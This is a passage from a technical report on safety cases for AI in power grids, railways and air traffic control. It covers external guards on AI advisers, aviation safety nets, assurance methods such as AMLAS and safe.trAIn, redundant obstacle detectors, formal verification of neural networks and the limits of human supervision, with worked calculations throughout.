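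Control rooms have tools for studying such events. Cassiadoro's team lists programs that assess dynamic behaviour and others that use measurements taken many times a second. But the team found little correlation between the tools, so staff have to view the outputs separately and draw their own conclusions. A guard connected only to the contingency analysis would lack the information that an experienced operator gets from the neighbouring screen.

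No control-room adviser can respond within two seconds, so relays and automatic reserves have to handle events that fast. The company can still stop the adviser from weakening these protections by studying fast events beforehand and turning the results into simple limits, such as a minimum amount of inertia, which the guard checks along with the flows.

### Rail: no collision, but possibly gridlock

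Suppose an agent that re-schedules trains requests a route for an express into a section where a freight train is standing. The interlocking refuses the route, as it would if a signaller requested it on bad advice from ADA-PMB, and automatic train protection stops the express if the driver fails to brake. Repeating the request does not change the result, so the agent cannot authorise a collision by itself.

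This argument holds only if the agent can do nothing but send requests and has no access to commands that override the protection. The agent must also be unable to change data that the protection relies on, such as the temporary speed restrictions that disappeared on the Cambrian lines. The interlocking only prevents conflicts between train movements, so detecting a person or a fallen tree on the track requires other equipment.

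Movements that are each safe can still leave trains deadlocked. Station B has two tracks and lies between two single-track sections. Two eastbound trains are standing in B when the agent sends a westbound train into the section to the east. The interlocking permits this because the section is clear. The westbound train cannot enter B because both tracks are occupied, and the eastbound trains cannot leave because the westbound train is in the section they need. No collision is possible, but none of the trains can continue unless one reverses.

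A guard can prevent this by looking further ahead than the interlocking does. It approves a move only if some order of moves would still take every train to its destination. Such an order existed until the westbound train entered the section, because the eastbound trains could have gone first. Searching for such an order can take too long on a large network, so the guard may have to use a cruder rule, such as letting a train enter a single-track section only after reserving a free track for it at the far end. This rule also forbids some harmless moves, which reduces the railway's capacity.

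Gridlock becomes dangerous when it lasts. Passengers on a train without ventilation or working toilets may eventually open the doors and climb down onto track that the interlocking treats as clear, because it doesn't detect people. People waiting at a level crossing that stays closed for half an hour may go round the barrier.

Delay also puts pressure on staff to use degraded procedures. If a signal fails, a signaller can authorise a train by voice to pass it at red under strict rules, and people then do the work of the interlocking. Suppose an agent runs the line so tightly that staff resort to this 30 times a year instead of 10, and that they make a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 times:

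30 × 1/1,000 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous mistakes per hour

Most of these mistakes would not end in a collision, but the rate for this one line is more than a thousand times the limit that the Cambrian specification set for the core hazard on a train. The agent never requested an unsafe route, so reviewers would find nothing wrong with its outputs. The railway can detect this effect by counting degraded movements and stranded trains before and after it introduces the agent.

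### Air traffic: keeping aircraft apart

Separation minima are the smallest distances that controllers may allow between aircraft. Under radar control, common values are five nautical miles horizontally en route and three near airports. Aircraft may pass closer than this horizontally if they are far enough apart in height. In much of the upper airspace, that means 1,000 feet if both are approved for the reduced vertical minimum and 2,000 feet otherwise.

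To detect a conflict, a program extends the paths of two aircraft into the future and calculates how close they will come. Let *r* be the position of aircraft B relative to aircraft A, and *v* its relative velocity. If both fly straight on at constant speed, the time until they are closest and their distance at that moment are:

t = −(r · v) ÷ |v|²

d = |r + t × v|

Suppose aircraft A flies east and aircraft B flies north at the same height, each covering 8 nautical miles a minute. A is 40 miles west of the point where their paths cross, and B is 44 miles south of it. They will be closest after 5.25 minutes, when they will be 2.8 miles apart, which is below the en-route minimum separation. If an AI proposes a path that delays B by half a minute, the closest distance grows to 5.7 miles.

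A guard can check every instruction from a learned component in this way before a controller or a data link sends it. But the result depends on the forecast. If a tailwind cancels B's half-minute delay, the conflict returns. The guard therefore has to add a margin for wind and late turns that grows with the length of the forecast.

The sector-planning tool in AI4REALNET needs a different check because it gives no instructions to aircraft. A guard can count the aircraft that would enter each proposed sector and compare the number with the sector's capacity. That capacity is an estimate of how much work a human controller can manage, not a physical limit. It may be wrong for the current mix of traffic or for a tired controller, even if the guard counts correctly.

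Two alerts back up the controller. The short term conflict alert, a program on the ground, warns of a present or imminent breach of the separation minima. It gives up to two minutes' warning, according to guidelines from EUROCONTROL (2017), the European organisation for the safety of air navigation. In that time the controller has to notice the alert, decide what to do and give an instruction, and the pilot has to confirm it and manoeuvre. Two airliners flying head-on at 8 miles a minute each are 32 miles apart two minutes before they meet. The warning can be much shorter if an aircraft turns or climbs unexpectedly, and EUROCONTROL does not expect the alert to detect every relevant conflict in time.

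The airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS) works in the cockpit. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb, descend or otherwise adjust their vertical speed. Its instructions take precedence over the controller's. According to the article *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, they aim to keep the aircraft only 300 to 700 feet apart vertically, so a successful manoeuvre can avoid a collision without restoring the separation minimum.

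### Whether a safety case may count the alerts

These alerts are known as safety nets. International aviation policy bars a company from arguing that an AI's occasional separation errors are tolerable because the cockpit safety net, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS), would catch them. ICAO's *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003), a paper from the United Nations aviation agency, excludes collision avoidance from the calculated level of safety for keeping aircraft separated. A companion paper, ICAO's *Historical and Future Role of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* (2003), says that in safety analyses ACAS "must not be invoked as a mitigating factor" after a loss of separation. Controllers must also work as if no aircraft carried the system, a rule still in force at the end of 2024.

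The rule for ground alerts is slightly less strict. Under the policy in EUROCONTROL's *Explanatory Material on Ground Based Safety Nets* (2010), a ground alert can be part of the protection against a hazard but never the only protection. A company that uses one this way has to explain what the alert contributes and what happens when it fails, and traffic must remain tolerably safe without it. The commentary printed with the policy is stricter in places, and at one point rejects safety nets as mitigation altogether. A company that wants to claim any safety credit for ground alerts should therefore agree on the interpretation with its regulator before building an argument on it.

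ICAO and EUROCONTROL do count the alerts when they consider the safety of the whole system. ICAO expects the overall level of safety to include collision avoidance, and EUROCONTROL lets companies include ground alerts when they determine the level of safety they have achieved. ACAS also has its own safety case, EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Post-implementation Safety Case* (2011).

The difference can decide whether an AI passes. Suppose traffic planned with an AI would lead to one collision in 10⁸ flight hours if there were no alerts, and the target is one in 10⁹. If the alerts prevented 95 per cent of these collisions:

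10⁻⁸ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ collisions per hour

This is well within the target. But ICAO's approach requires separation to meet its own target first, and here separation misses that target by a factor of ten.

*Why the Eurocontrol Safety Regulation Commission Policy on Safety Nets* (2004) argued that an earlier version of the European policy was wrong. It reasoned that passengers care whether aircraft collide, so a hazard analysis should include everything that prevents deaths, and that leaving out the alerts would tend to slow safety improvements. The objection has some force, because a company that gets no credit for a better alert has less reason to pay for one. The 2010 policy, which replaced the version the paper criticized, partly addresses the objection by counting the alerts in the achieved level.

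There are also good reasons to leave the other layers of protection out of the first calculation. People tend to take more risk when they feel protected, which psychologists call risk compensation, and EUROCONTROL warns that controllers may come to rely on an alert without noticing it. The 95 per cent in the example would have come from past traffic, where separation failed rarely and for particular reasons, and an AI may fail for different ones. The layers also share some data, especially the altitude that each aircraft reports. If that altitude is wrong, the AI, the controller and both alerts may all be wrong at once, so one cannot simply multiply their failure rates.

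A company that adds AI to air traffic control must therefore check the AI's instructions with a separate protection that acts before the alerts. It also cannot use the alerts to justify more traffic, since EUROCONTROL tells companies to ignore them when calculating a sector's capacity. The company must also examine how the AI affects the alerts. ICAO requires this kind of analysis for each new method of separation. For instance, an AI that saves fuel with steep climbs towards occupied levels could set off many needless alerts even though every aircraft levels off where it should.

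The AI's data should stay out of the alerts as far as possible. Experts advising ICAO decided against giving ACAS more information to reduce needless alerts, because an error in that information could disable separation and collision avoidance together. Ground alerts are less strictly isolated. They may use the flight level that a controller has assigned to an aircraft, which avoids warnings about a climb that will end in time. If a learned tool enters the wrong level, that error could both cause a conflict and suppress or delay the alert for it.

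### How the sectors differ

| Sector | Safe stop | How fast danger develops | The guard's picture of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | None, since cutting off customers is itself a harm | Minutes for a hot line, seconds for frequency and voltage | An estimate from measurements and breaker positions |
| Rail | A stationary train, for a limited time | About a minute to stop from 144 km/h, and much longer for gridlock to become dangerous | Reliable for trains, blind to people and obstacles |
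| Air traffic | None for aircraft in flight | Often two minutes or less after an alert | Radar and transponder data that several layers share |

A railway guard can stop trains safely, and its data also errs on the safe side, because track equipment generally reports a section as occupied if it breaks. In the grid, a breaker wrongly recorded as open or closed can be unsafe either way. The N-1 check then tests the wrong grid configuration and may approve a switching step that overloads the real grid. In air traffic, the conflict alert omits any aircraft whose transponder does not report its altitude.

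Aircraft in flight have no safe stop, so even the backup needs checking against other traffic. The nearest thing to a stop for a landing aircraft is a go-around, in which the pilot breaks off the approach and climbs away. *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Beller, Humm and colleagues, 2022) gives a European average of 3 go-arounds per 1,000 approaches, or about two a day at an airport with 640 daily landings. If the controller has just cleared another aircraft for take-off and the two routes conflict, the go-around can lead to a loss of separation. An AI that fits a departure into every gap between landings makes this more likely.

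Beller and colleagues studied a learned tool that predicts go-arounds so that controllers can hold back a departure. Such a tool could give controllers more time when it predicts a go-around, but the safety case would still have to cover the ones the tool misses. The spacing between landings and departures therefore cannot depend on the tool.

### Harm from steps that each pass the check

Some dangers arise even when the guard correctly approves every step, for example because several people or machines act at the same time. Suppose a power line between two regions has 100 MW to spare, and each region's control centre has its own learned adviser. Each adviser proposes to shift 60 MW on to the line, and each plan passes its own simulation, but together they exceed the limit by 20 MW. Mussi and colleagues stress that regional decisions have to fit into one strategy because their effects cascade.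 A railway interlocking avoids the equivalent problem by reserving a section for one train before it processes the next request. Grid companies could reserve spare capacity in the same way, leaving only 40 MW for the second adviser's plan.

Steps can also use up the remedies that later safety depends on. Suppose the battery in the city can deliver 100 MW for one hour, and the N-1 check relies on it in case a line fails. An optimiser discharges it at full power for 15 minutes to avoid buying expensive electricity. The flows on the lines fall, so the step passes. After three more such steps the battery is empty. If the check covers only flows and still lists the battery as a remedy, it will keep passing even though the city can no longer withstand the loss of a line. The same happens with switches that need a pause before they can operate again. The guard therefore has to treat stored energy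 and waiting times as part of the grid's state, and reject any step that leaves no working backup.

In air traffic, a tool can overload the controller one aircraft at a time. Each new aircraft may enter the sector on a path free of conflicts, but the number of pairs that could come into conflict grows faster than the number of aircraft:

number of pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Ten aircraft form 45 pairs, and 15 form 105, so 50% more aircraft create more than twice as many possible conflicts. The extra pairs may cause little work on a calm day, but when a thunderstorm forces every aircraft to turn, the controller has to sort them all out. Checking each flight path separately would not reveal this problem, so the guard also has to limit the sector's total load, leaving enough spare capacity for a storm.

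A learned optimiser also tends to move the network towards whatever limit the guard enforces, because its savings usually come from using up spare margin. Errors in the guard's model then matter more than they did under human planning. Suppose the simulated flow on a line differs from the real flow by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 per cent of the limit. If operators keep the simulated flow at 94 per cent of the limit, the real flow exceeds the limit about 0.13 per cent of the time. If an optimiser keeps it at 99 per cent, the real flow exceeds the limit about 31 per cent of the time, even though every step passed the guard's check. The company can measure the model's error and set the guard's limit three standard deviations below the real one, which in this example gives up 6 per cent of the line's capacity.

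## Evidence about the learned component itself

On a driverless train, a learned component has to detect people and fallen trees, which the interlocking does not. A conventional guard cannot check this component because, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, the system has no independent information about the world to compare with what the component detects.

Railways have long avoided the problem by keeping obstacles off the track. Driverless metros have run for decades on secured track with platform doors, as Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) note in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*. Conventional checks can also work for objects with a prescribed appearance. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) found them promising for railway signs, which engineers can define formally, but left obstacles, which have no prescribed appearance, to future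 work.

A simple emergency brake of the kind fitted to cars reacts too late for a train. With the braking rate and reaction time used earlier, a train at 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) needs:

33.3 × 2 + 33.3² ÷ (2 × 0.7) ≈ 860 metres

At that distance, a person half a metre wide spans about three pixels in a camera image that is 4,000 pixels wide and covers a 40-degree view. The detector must also determine whether the person is on the train's track or beside it. On an open line, the safety case therefore needs evidence about the learned component itself.

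### From a hazard to a tested network

The best-known method for producing such evidence is AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It has six stages that run alongside development, and each ends with an argument written in goal structuring notation. If a late test fails, engineers go back to an earlier stage. The method covers only the learned component, and mainly supervised models that stop learning before they enter service. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) combines AMLAS with separate arguments about the safety of the whole system and the ethics of using it.

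In the scoping stage, engineers decide which safety requirements the component has to meet. For a train, one might be that the detector reports an obstacle if a person is on the track within 860 metres. The requirement does not mention neural networks because it would be the same for any technology. If a conventional sensor or a human could also detect the hazard, the engineers can demand less of the network. AMLAS assumes that the system's own safety requirements are right, so engineers have to prove that in the safety case for the whole system.

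Next, the engineers translate each requirement into something they can measure on the model. Hawkins and colleagues give examples for a pedestrian detector, which must find any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and place an object within 5 pixels of its true position. Other requirements concern robustness, such as working in all expected lighting and whatever the person's pose. Overall accuracy is not enough, because some mistakes are worse than others. Reading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is more dangerous than reading it as 30 mph. Experts then review the requirements, or engineers simulate a system that meets them and observe whether it is safe. This check matters because requirements that sound strict may not be. If an accuracy of 0.93 means missing 7 people in 100, the rest of the system has to compensate for a very large number of misses.

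The third stage concerns data, which must meet four kinds of requirement:

- Relevance: the images come from cameras mounted as they will be on the train.
- Completeness: they cover the times of day, weather and other conditions in the operational design domain.
- Accuracy: the labels are right.
- Balance: no important group of cases is too rare.

Completeness soon becomes expensive. For a detector of 43 kinds of road sign, Hawkins and colleagues combine seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction:

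43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations

Few projects can collect examples of them all, so the engineers have to list the gaps and explain why each is acceptable. They then divide the data into three sets. Developers train the model on one and test drafts of it on another. They never see the third, the verification set, which should concentrate on hard cases that might break the model. If they saw it, they could correct the model's errors on those particular images without fixing the underlying weakness.

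In the fourth stage, developers train several candidate models, choose one and record the reasons for their decisions. In the fifth, an independent team verifies the chosen model, with at least one test or mathematical proof for every requirement. Hawkins and colleagues imagine a network that predicts a car's stopping distance and behaves safely at every tested value except three. The team may then have to gather more data around those values to find out which conditions cause the failures.

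In deployment, the last stage, engineers install the model on the real hardware, test the whole system and monitor the assumptions behind the evidence, such as "daylight only". They also list the errors they expect and design the system to tolerate them. In one example, a car decides whether a pedestrian is present by a majority over several camera frames. If the detector is right in 80 per cent of frames and its errors are independent, a majority of five frames is right 94 per cent of the time. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in dark clothing in one frame is likely to miss them in the next. If the detector gets all five frames right or all five wrong, the majority is still right only 80 per cent of the time.

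Dispatching and grid agents trained by reinforcement learning need a different version of AMLAS, because nobody can label each action as right or wrong. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) provides one. Its requirements apply to whole runs. For example, a small vehicle must reach its goal on at least 60 per cent of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. Plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the three data sets, and an independent team writes the verification plan. The simulator supplies the data, so it must meet the data requirements. A railway that trains an agent in a simulator would need evidence that the simulated trains brake, stop and break down like its real ones.

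AMLAS sets out what engineers should argue but not what standard is good enough. It also does not start from the known weaknesses of neural networks. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) adds that even a published case study with very narrow operating conditions produced a huge argument, and it was unclear whether the argument was complete.

### The 22 concerns of safe.trAIn

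The German research project safe.trAIn took the opposite approach and started from a list of AI-specific issues that may make a system less safe. Under its method, the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns, the safety case has to show that the developers have dealt with every concern on the list. The project developed a safety argument for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train, and created and assessed an example safety case of limited scope. Zeller and Schnitzer, both of Siemens, report the outcome for all 22 concerns.

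| Concerns (project's numbering) | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification of the operational design domain (1) | A defined process that yields several kinds of evidence | Method available |
| Inadequate planning of performance requirements (2), insufficient development documentation (3), untrustworthy data source (6), missing data understanding (7), poor model design choices (13) | Reviews and documents | Method available |
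| Inappropriate transparency to stakeholders (4) | Records of the whole life cycle and a user manual | Method available |
| AI-related hardware issues (5) | Tests on the target hardware, including speed | Method available |
| Discriminative data bias (8), inaccurate labels (9), insufficient data representation (10), inappropriate data splitting (11) | Measurements of data quality | Method available |
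| Over- and underfitting (14), lack of explainability (15), lack of robustness (17) | Training curves, performance analyses, and tests of explanations and robustness | Method available |
| Integration issues (19) | Established practice for safety-critical software | Method available |
| Operational data issues (20) | Test tracks, or running alongside normal operation without control | Method available |
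| Problems with synthetic data (12) | Ways to measure the gap exist, but no convincing demonstration | Not shown |
| Unreliability in corner cases (16) | Needs a way to find the corner cases and a reliable detector of unfamiliar scenes | Not shown |
| Uncertainty (18) | Not addressed in the project | Not shown |
| Data drift (21) | Methods exist, but the project did not apply them | Not shown |
| Concept drift (22) | None | Ruled out as irrelevant |

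For 17 concerns, "method available" means only that the project identified a way to produce evidence. Zeller and Schnitzer publish neither the thresholds nor the detector's scores. They rule out concept drift, a change in what counts as an obstacle, because people will not evolve during the life of a train. That reasoning holds for people, but less clearly for what they ride or push across a level crossing. A train may be in service for 30 years, and electric scooters became common in far less time.

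### From a concern to a threshold

A concern such as "lack of robustness" is too vague to test. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) breaks each concern down into goals for the particular use, and then into requirements that a reviewer can judge as met or not met. The paper demonstrates this on a component that marks which pixels of a camera image show the track.

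One goal for dealing with inaccurate labels is a sound labelling process. This requires, among other things, written guidelines and a test of whether the image labellers know them. Without guidelines, one person might mark only the metal rails and another the whole track bed. A second goal is to measure how much wrong labels matter. Engineers train the same model twice, once on accurate labels and once on deliberately spoiled ones, and the difference in performance must stay below a threshold. A third goal is to correct wrong labels, using software that finds suspicious ones for a human to fix.

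The approach to synthetic data is similar. Accidents are rare, so developers have to train partly on simulated or altered images. The detector's average performance on real and synthetic images must not differ by more than a set amount. Since this result depends heavily on the images chosen, Schnitzer and colleagues also compare how the network's artificial neurons respond to the two kinds of image. If the responses clearly differ, the synthetic images are suspect even when the performance scores are similar.

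The case for robustness begins with an argument that attacks with manipulated images are too unlikely to matter here, which experts in safety, AI and railways must approve. The detector must then reach a separate threshold for each natural disturbance: sensor noise, poor light, dirt or droplets on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric changes to the image. A further analysis searches for unlisted weaknesses.

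The proposed score for the track detector is intersection over union:

IoU = track pixels marked correctly ÷ pixels that are track, were marked as track, or both

If an image contains 10,000 track pixels and the detector marks 9,000 pixels, 8,500 of them correctly, the score is 8,500 ÷ 10,500, or 0.81. The developers might require 0.95. But near track fills far more of the image than distant track. On straight, level track visible from 10 metres ahead, the part beyond 100 metres accounts for about (10 ÷ 100)², or 1 per cent, of the track pixels. A detector that misses everything beyond 100 metres can still score 0.99, although the train needs 860 metres to stop. A safety case should set separate thresholds for different distances.

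Schnitzer and colleagues leave the thresholds as symbols and want a mixed team of experts to set them. They warn that it may be unclear how a component's score affects the safety of the whole train, and that a fixed threshold could create false confidence. The method gives a yes-or-no result, but the safety of the train still depends on how well the experts chose the thresholds.

### What an assessor could approve

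On this evidence, an independent assessor could not approve a driverless regional train on an open line. Four claims lack adequate support, and good results on the other concerns cannot make up for that. All four are about how the detector behaves when the scene differs from its training data or when its output should be treated as uncertain, as may be the case when a person is on the track at night in heavy snow.

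The lack of evidence on synthetic data also weakens the robustness claim, which the project counts as covered. Developers have too few real images of fog or droplets on the lens, so they test robustness on altered images. Those tests prove little until somebody shows that the detector responds to altered images as it does to real ones.

According to Zeller and Schnitzer, the railway software standard EN 50716 describes the challenges of AI only in general terms, in an annex. The automotive specification ISO/PAS 8800 describes how to build an assurance argument for AI but does not specify the AI safety requirements that must be met. An assessor therefore has no official threshold to compare with the one the project has set.

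The detector could still be used where something else covers the open claims. It could back up a driver who is also watching the track, or run on a fenced line, where it would have to deal with far fewer obstacles. It could also run in shadow mode during normal service, receiving live images without controlling the train. This would gradually provide the real data that the synthetic images have to match.

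### Six channels and one target

If a single detector is not good enough, engineers can combine several that work in different ways. Gleirscher and colleagues analyse this approach for unstaffed freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when an obstacle is present. They accept at most 10⁻⁷ such failures per hour, which corresponds to safety integrity level 3, because a freight train endangers fewer people than a passenger train.

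Their basic module has two channels with separate cameras and processors, one using conventional image processing and the other a neural network. It reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. The complete system has three modules, each with different software and training, and brakes the train unless all three agree. An obstacle therefore goes unnoticed only if all six channels miss it.

Published results suggested that no channel misses less than 2 per cent of obstacles. The example uses 4 per cent and assumes that an obstacle or a badly degraded image occurs twice a day. For one module:

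0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 misses per obstacle

2 ÷ 24 × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour

The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵ for this last figure, which does not follow from its own inputs, but both values are hundreds of times too high. For three modules:

2 ÷ 24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour

This is almost 300 times better than the target, although each channel misses one obstacle in 25. The result depends almost entirely on multiplying the probabilities, which is correct only if the channels fail independently.

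Suppose instead that a small share of one module's misses affects all three modules at once:

| Share of a module's misses common to all three | Dangerous failures per hour | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 290 times lower |
| 0.01% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 times lower |
| 0.075% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | Equal |
| 1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 13 times higher |
| 10% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 130 times higher |

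The system fails to meet its target if more than about one in 1,300 of a module's misses are common to all three modules. The paper does not test whether the modules share more misses than that.

There are good reasons to expect common misses. Programmers who write the same program separately still tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everyone. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) traces this finding to an experiment by Knight and Leveson in 1986 and to the theory that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. The same may be true of detectors. Suppose 2 per cent of obstacles are so hard to see that each channel misses them nine times out of ten, and each channel misses about 2.2 per cent of the rest. Its average is still 4 per cent. But for all six channels together:

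0.02 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.0106 misses per obstacle

2 ÷ 24 × 0.0106 ≈ 8.9 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour

The train would then overlook an obstacle about every seven weeks, a rate nearly 9,000 times the target.

Gleirscher and colleagues do not simply take independence for granted. Fog, snow or a sandstorm can blind all the cameras at once, so they expect the sensors to detect this and stop the train. They also propose a statistical test of which pixels each channel used to reach its decision. If the two patterns are related, the developers retrain the network. This can reveal channels that work alike, but channels that look at different pixels can still miss the same person in the dark. A direct test would have to count common misses. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they stay within the limit of 1.2 in a million obstacles, the railway would need:

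−ln(0.05) ÷ (1.2 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 2.5 million independent obstacles without a common miss

At two a day, this would take one train more than 3,400 years. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise see no feasible way to validate that failures are independent, but they accept that tests can justify modest confidence in independence and reveal signs that it is absent.

The search for unknown types of obstacle has a similar limit. Gleirscher and colleagues divide the images that a network recognises into classes, then draw images at random from a large database until every class has appeared. From the number of draws, they estimate how likely it is that the network has overlooked a whole type of obstacle. The method works only if the database resembles the real track, because drawing more images cannot reveal a type of obstacle that is missing from the database.

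Using different kinds of sensor helps, but it doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) compared neural networks that saw simple digit shapes from different directions and concluded that their independence can't be assumed. The study did not test combinations of camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). A radar may well keep working when sunlight blinds a camera, but *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that frozen images or software delays can corrupt sensor data before the system combines it. It adds that wear and bad weather together can produce errors that look like an ordinary cluttered scene.

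Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, express the limit without assuming that detectors fail independently. Suppose two detectors look at a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. The reliability of the combination then lies between one third, the share that both find, and two thirds, the share that at least one finds. No voting rule can recover the dog, because both detectors missed it. A supplier should therefore report how often all the detectors miss the same obstacle, as well as the accuracy of each.

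The freight train's rule of braking on any single report also multiplies false alarms. At the false-alarm rate assumed earlier for a single guard, six channels brake the train about 95 times a year instead of 16. Requiring two reports before braking would reduce these stops but increase the number of missed obstacles.

The calculation also lacks a basis in the railway standards, as the paper acknowledges. EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, and a network that fails to recognise something has a systematic fault. The paper therefore uses ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that allows for such faults. This makes the argument admissible, but an assessor would still have to ask for evidence of independence.

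### Proving properties of a network

Engineers can prove some properties of a neural network for every input in a stated range, including untested ones. They write the network as equations and inequalities, add constraints that limit the inputs to that range, and use a program called a solver to search for an input that violates the desired property. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the property is proved, and any input it does find is a counterexample for the engineers to investigate.

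Take a tiny network that predicts the load on a power line from one input, *x*, which lies between 0 and 1. It has two artificial neurons, each of which outputs zero when its sum is negative:

a = max(0, 2x − 1)

b = max(0, 1 − x)

y = a + b

The solver tries to prove that the prediction *y* never exceeds 1.2 by looking for an input *x* between 0 and 1 that gives *y* > 1.2. If *x* is at most 0.5, *a* is zero and *y* equals 1 − *x*, so *x* would have to be below −0.2. If *x* is more than 0.5, *y* equals *x*, so *x* would have to be above 1.2. Neither is possible, so the property holds for every input between 0 and 1.

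Each neuron can double the number of cases. A network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, so a practical solver has to rule out huge groups of cases at once by calculating upper and lower bounds for each neuron. Crude bounds are fast to calculate but may be too loose to prove anything. In the example, *a* and *b* can each reach 1, so adding their maximums gives *y* an upper bound of 2, although *y* never exceeds 1.

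The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Researchers replaced its large table of instructions with 45 small neural networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the two speeds. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used their solver, Reluplex, to prove properties of the networks. One was that the networks they checked never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder within a defined range is straight ahead and approaching. The solver found counterexamples to some other properties. Hawkins and colleagues describe a related tool, DeepSafe, which found regions of inputs where a network always advises a weak left turn.

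Such proofs show how the network responds to its inputs, but not that those inputs are correct or that the aircraft will turn in time. Hawkins and colleagues also require evidence that the mathematical model matches the deployed network and that the proved property captures the intended meaning of the safety requirement.

Neural networks can approximate optimal power flow, the calculation that finds the cheapest output for each power station within the grid's limits. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020), Andreas Venzke and colleagues calculated the worst violation of those limits that such a network could produce for any permitted demand, using test grids with up to 300 nodes. The proved worst case was up to ten times as bad as the worst one found by conventional sampling, and it tended to lie at the edge of the range on which the network had trained. Training on a wider range than the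 network would need in service reduced the worst-case violation.

If the proof shows that the neural network's plan overloads a line by at most 8 MW, the grid company can give the neural network a limit 8 MW below the real one, provided it repeats the proof with the new limit. The proof is much stronger evidence than an accuracy figure because it covers every demand within the specified range, though it does not cover demands outside it.

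Image detectors are harder to verify, partly because of their size. Since 2022 an annual competition for verification tools has included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but the tools only have to prove that it is robust to very small changes in particular images. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, such guarantees had not scaled to a self-driving car's object detector by June 2025, and a robust network can still be wrong. Another reason is that nobody knows how to write "there is a person on the track" as inequalities between pixels, the way engineers can write "the intruder is straight ahead" as a few inequalities. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a proof that no pixel change below 0.06 alters the result, which is little evidence of how the detector will perform in rain.

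Proofs suit small networks whose inputs are measured quantities, such as flows, speeds and distances. For obstacle detection, they can support individual claims but cannot replace tests on real images.

### An AI controller in a test for trainees

In air traffic control, engineers can measure most of the inputs but find it hard to define good control as a formula. Project Bluebird therefore tests AI agents with the regulator-approved simulator exercises that trainee controllers have to pass, and human instructors help judge the results. NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter develop the agents, which direct simulated traffic in a digital copy of British airspace.

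These exercises give better evidence than a score invented by the developers, because they come from people who know the job and because instructors can notice an instruction that keeps aircraft apart but would confuse a pilot or the next controller. A pass shows that the agent met the required standard in those exercises, with the simulator's traffic and aircraft behaviour.

Passing the exercises does not show that an agent, or a trainee, is ready to control real traffic. Trainees go on to handle live traffic beside a qualified controller before they work alone. Examiners also do not need to test trainees for abilities that almost every adult has, such as noticing that a pilot sounds confused or asking for help when the radar picture makes no sense. An agent may pass every exercise without any of these abilities, so its developers have to identify them and write tests for each.

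The number of exercises is also small. If an agent passes 30 independent ones without a failure:

−ln(0.05) ÷ 30 ≈ 0.10

With 95 per cent confidence, the agent fails in at most about 10 per cent of comparable exercises, which is far too weak a bound for keeping aircraft apart. The agent can be tested more extensively than a person, because it can take thousands of varied exercises without getting tired or remembering the previous ones. The developers must keep some exercises out of its training, as AMLAS requires for verification data, or it may pass only because it has learned those exercises. They also need an automatic way to mark the exercises, since instructors cannot watch thousands of them.

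If a company installed the same agent in 100 air traffic sectors, any weakness in it would be present in all of them. Human controllers differ, so a weakness in one usually affects one sector at a time. A storm that crossed several sectors could trigger the same mistake by the agent in each, just when neighbouring controllers would normally help one another. The pass mark should therefore be higher for an agent than for a person, and the tests should include several copies working side by side.

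## Human supervision as a safeguard

A company that cannot prove a learned component safe often promises that an operator will approve each of the component's actions. This can save a great deal of work because, according to EASA (2026), an AI-based tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. The safety case therefore has to show that operators verify the output.

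The claim to prove is that the operator stops a dangerous proposal before it takes effect. It depends on five others:

- Time: the operator can examine the proposal and act before the last time to decide.
- Information: the operator can check the state of the network without relying on the AI or its data.
- Recognition: the operator can tell a bad proposal from a good one.
- Alternative: the operator has another action that works.
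- Skill: the operator can still carry out that action after years of following advice.

Suppose these claims hold in 95, 90, 80, 95 and 95 per cent of cases, where each figure counts only the cases in which the earlier claims hold:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.62

The operator would let 38 of every 100 dangerous proposals through. A protection function that acts on demand must fail fewer than 10 times in 100 to reach even the lowest safety integrity level.

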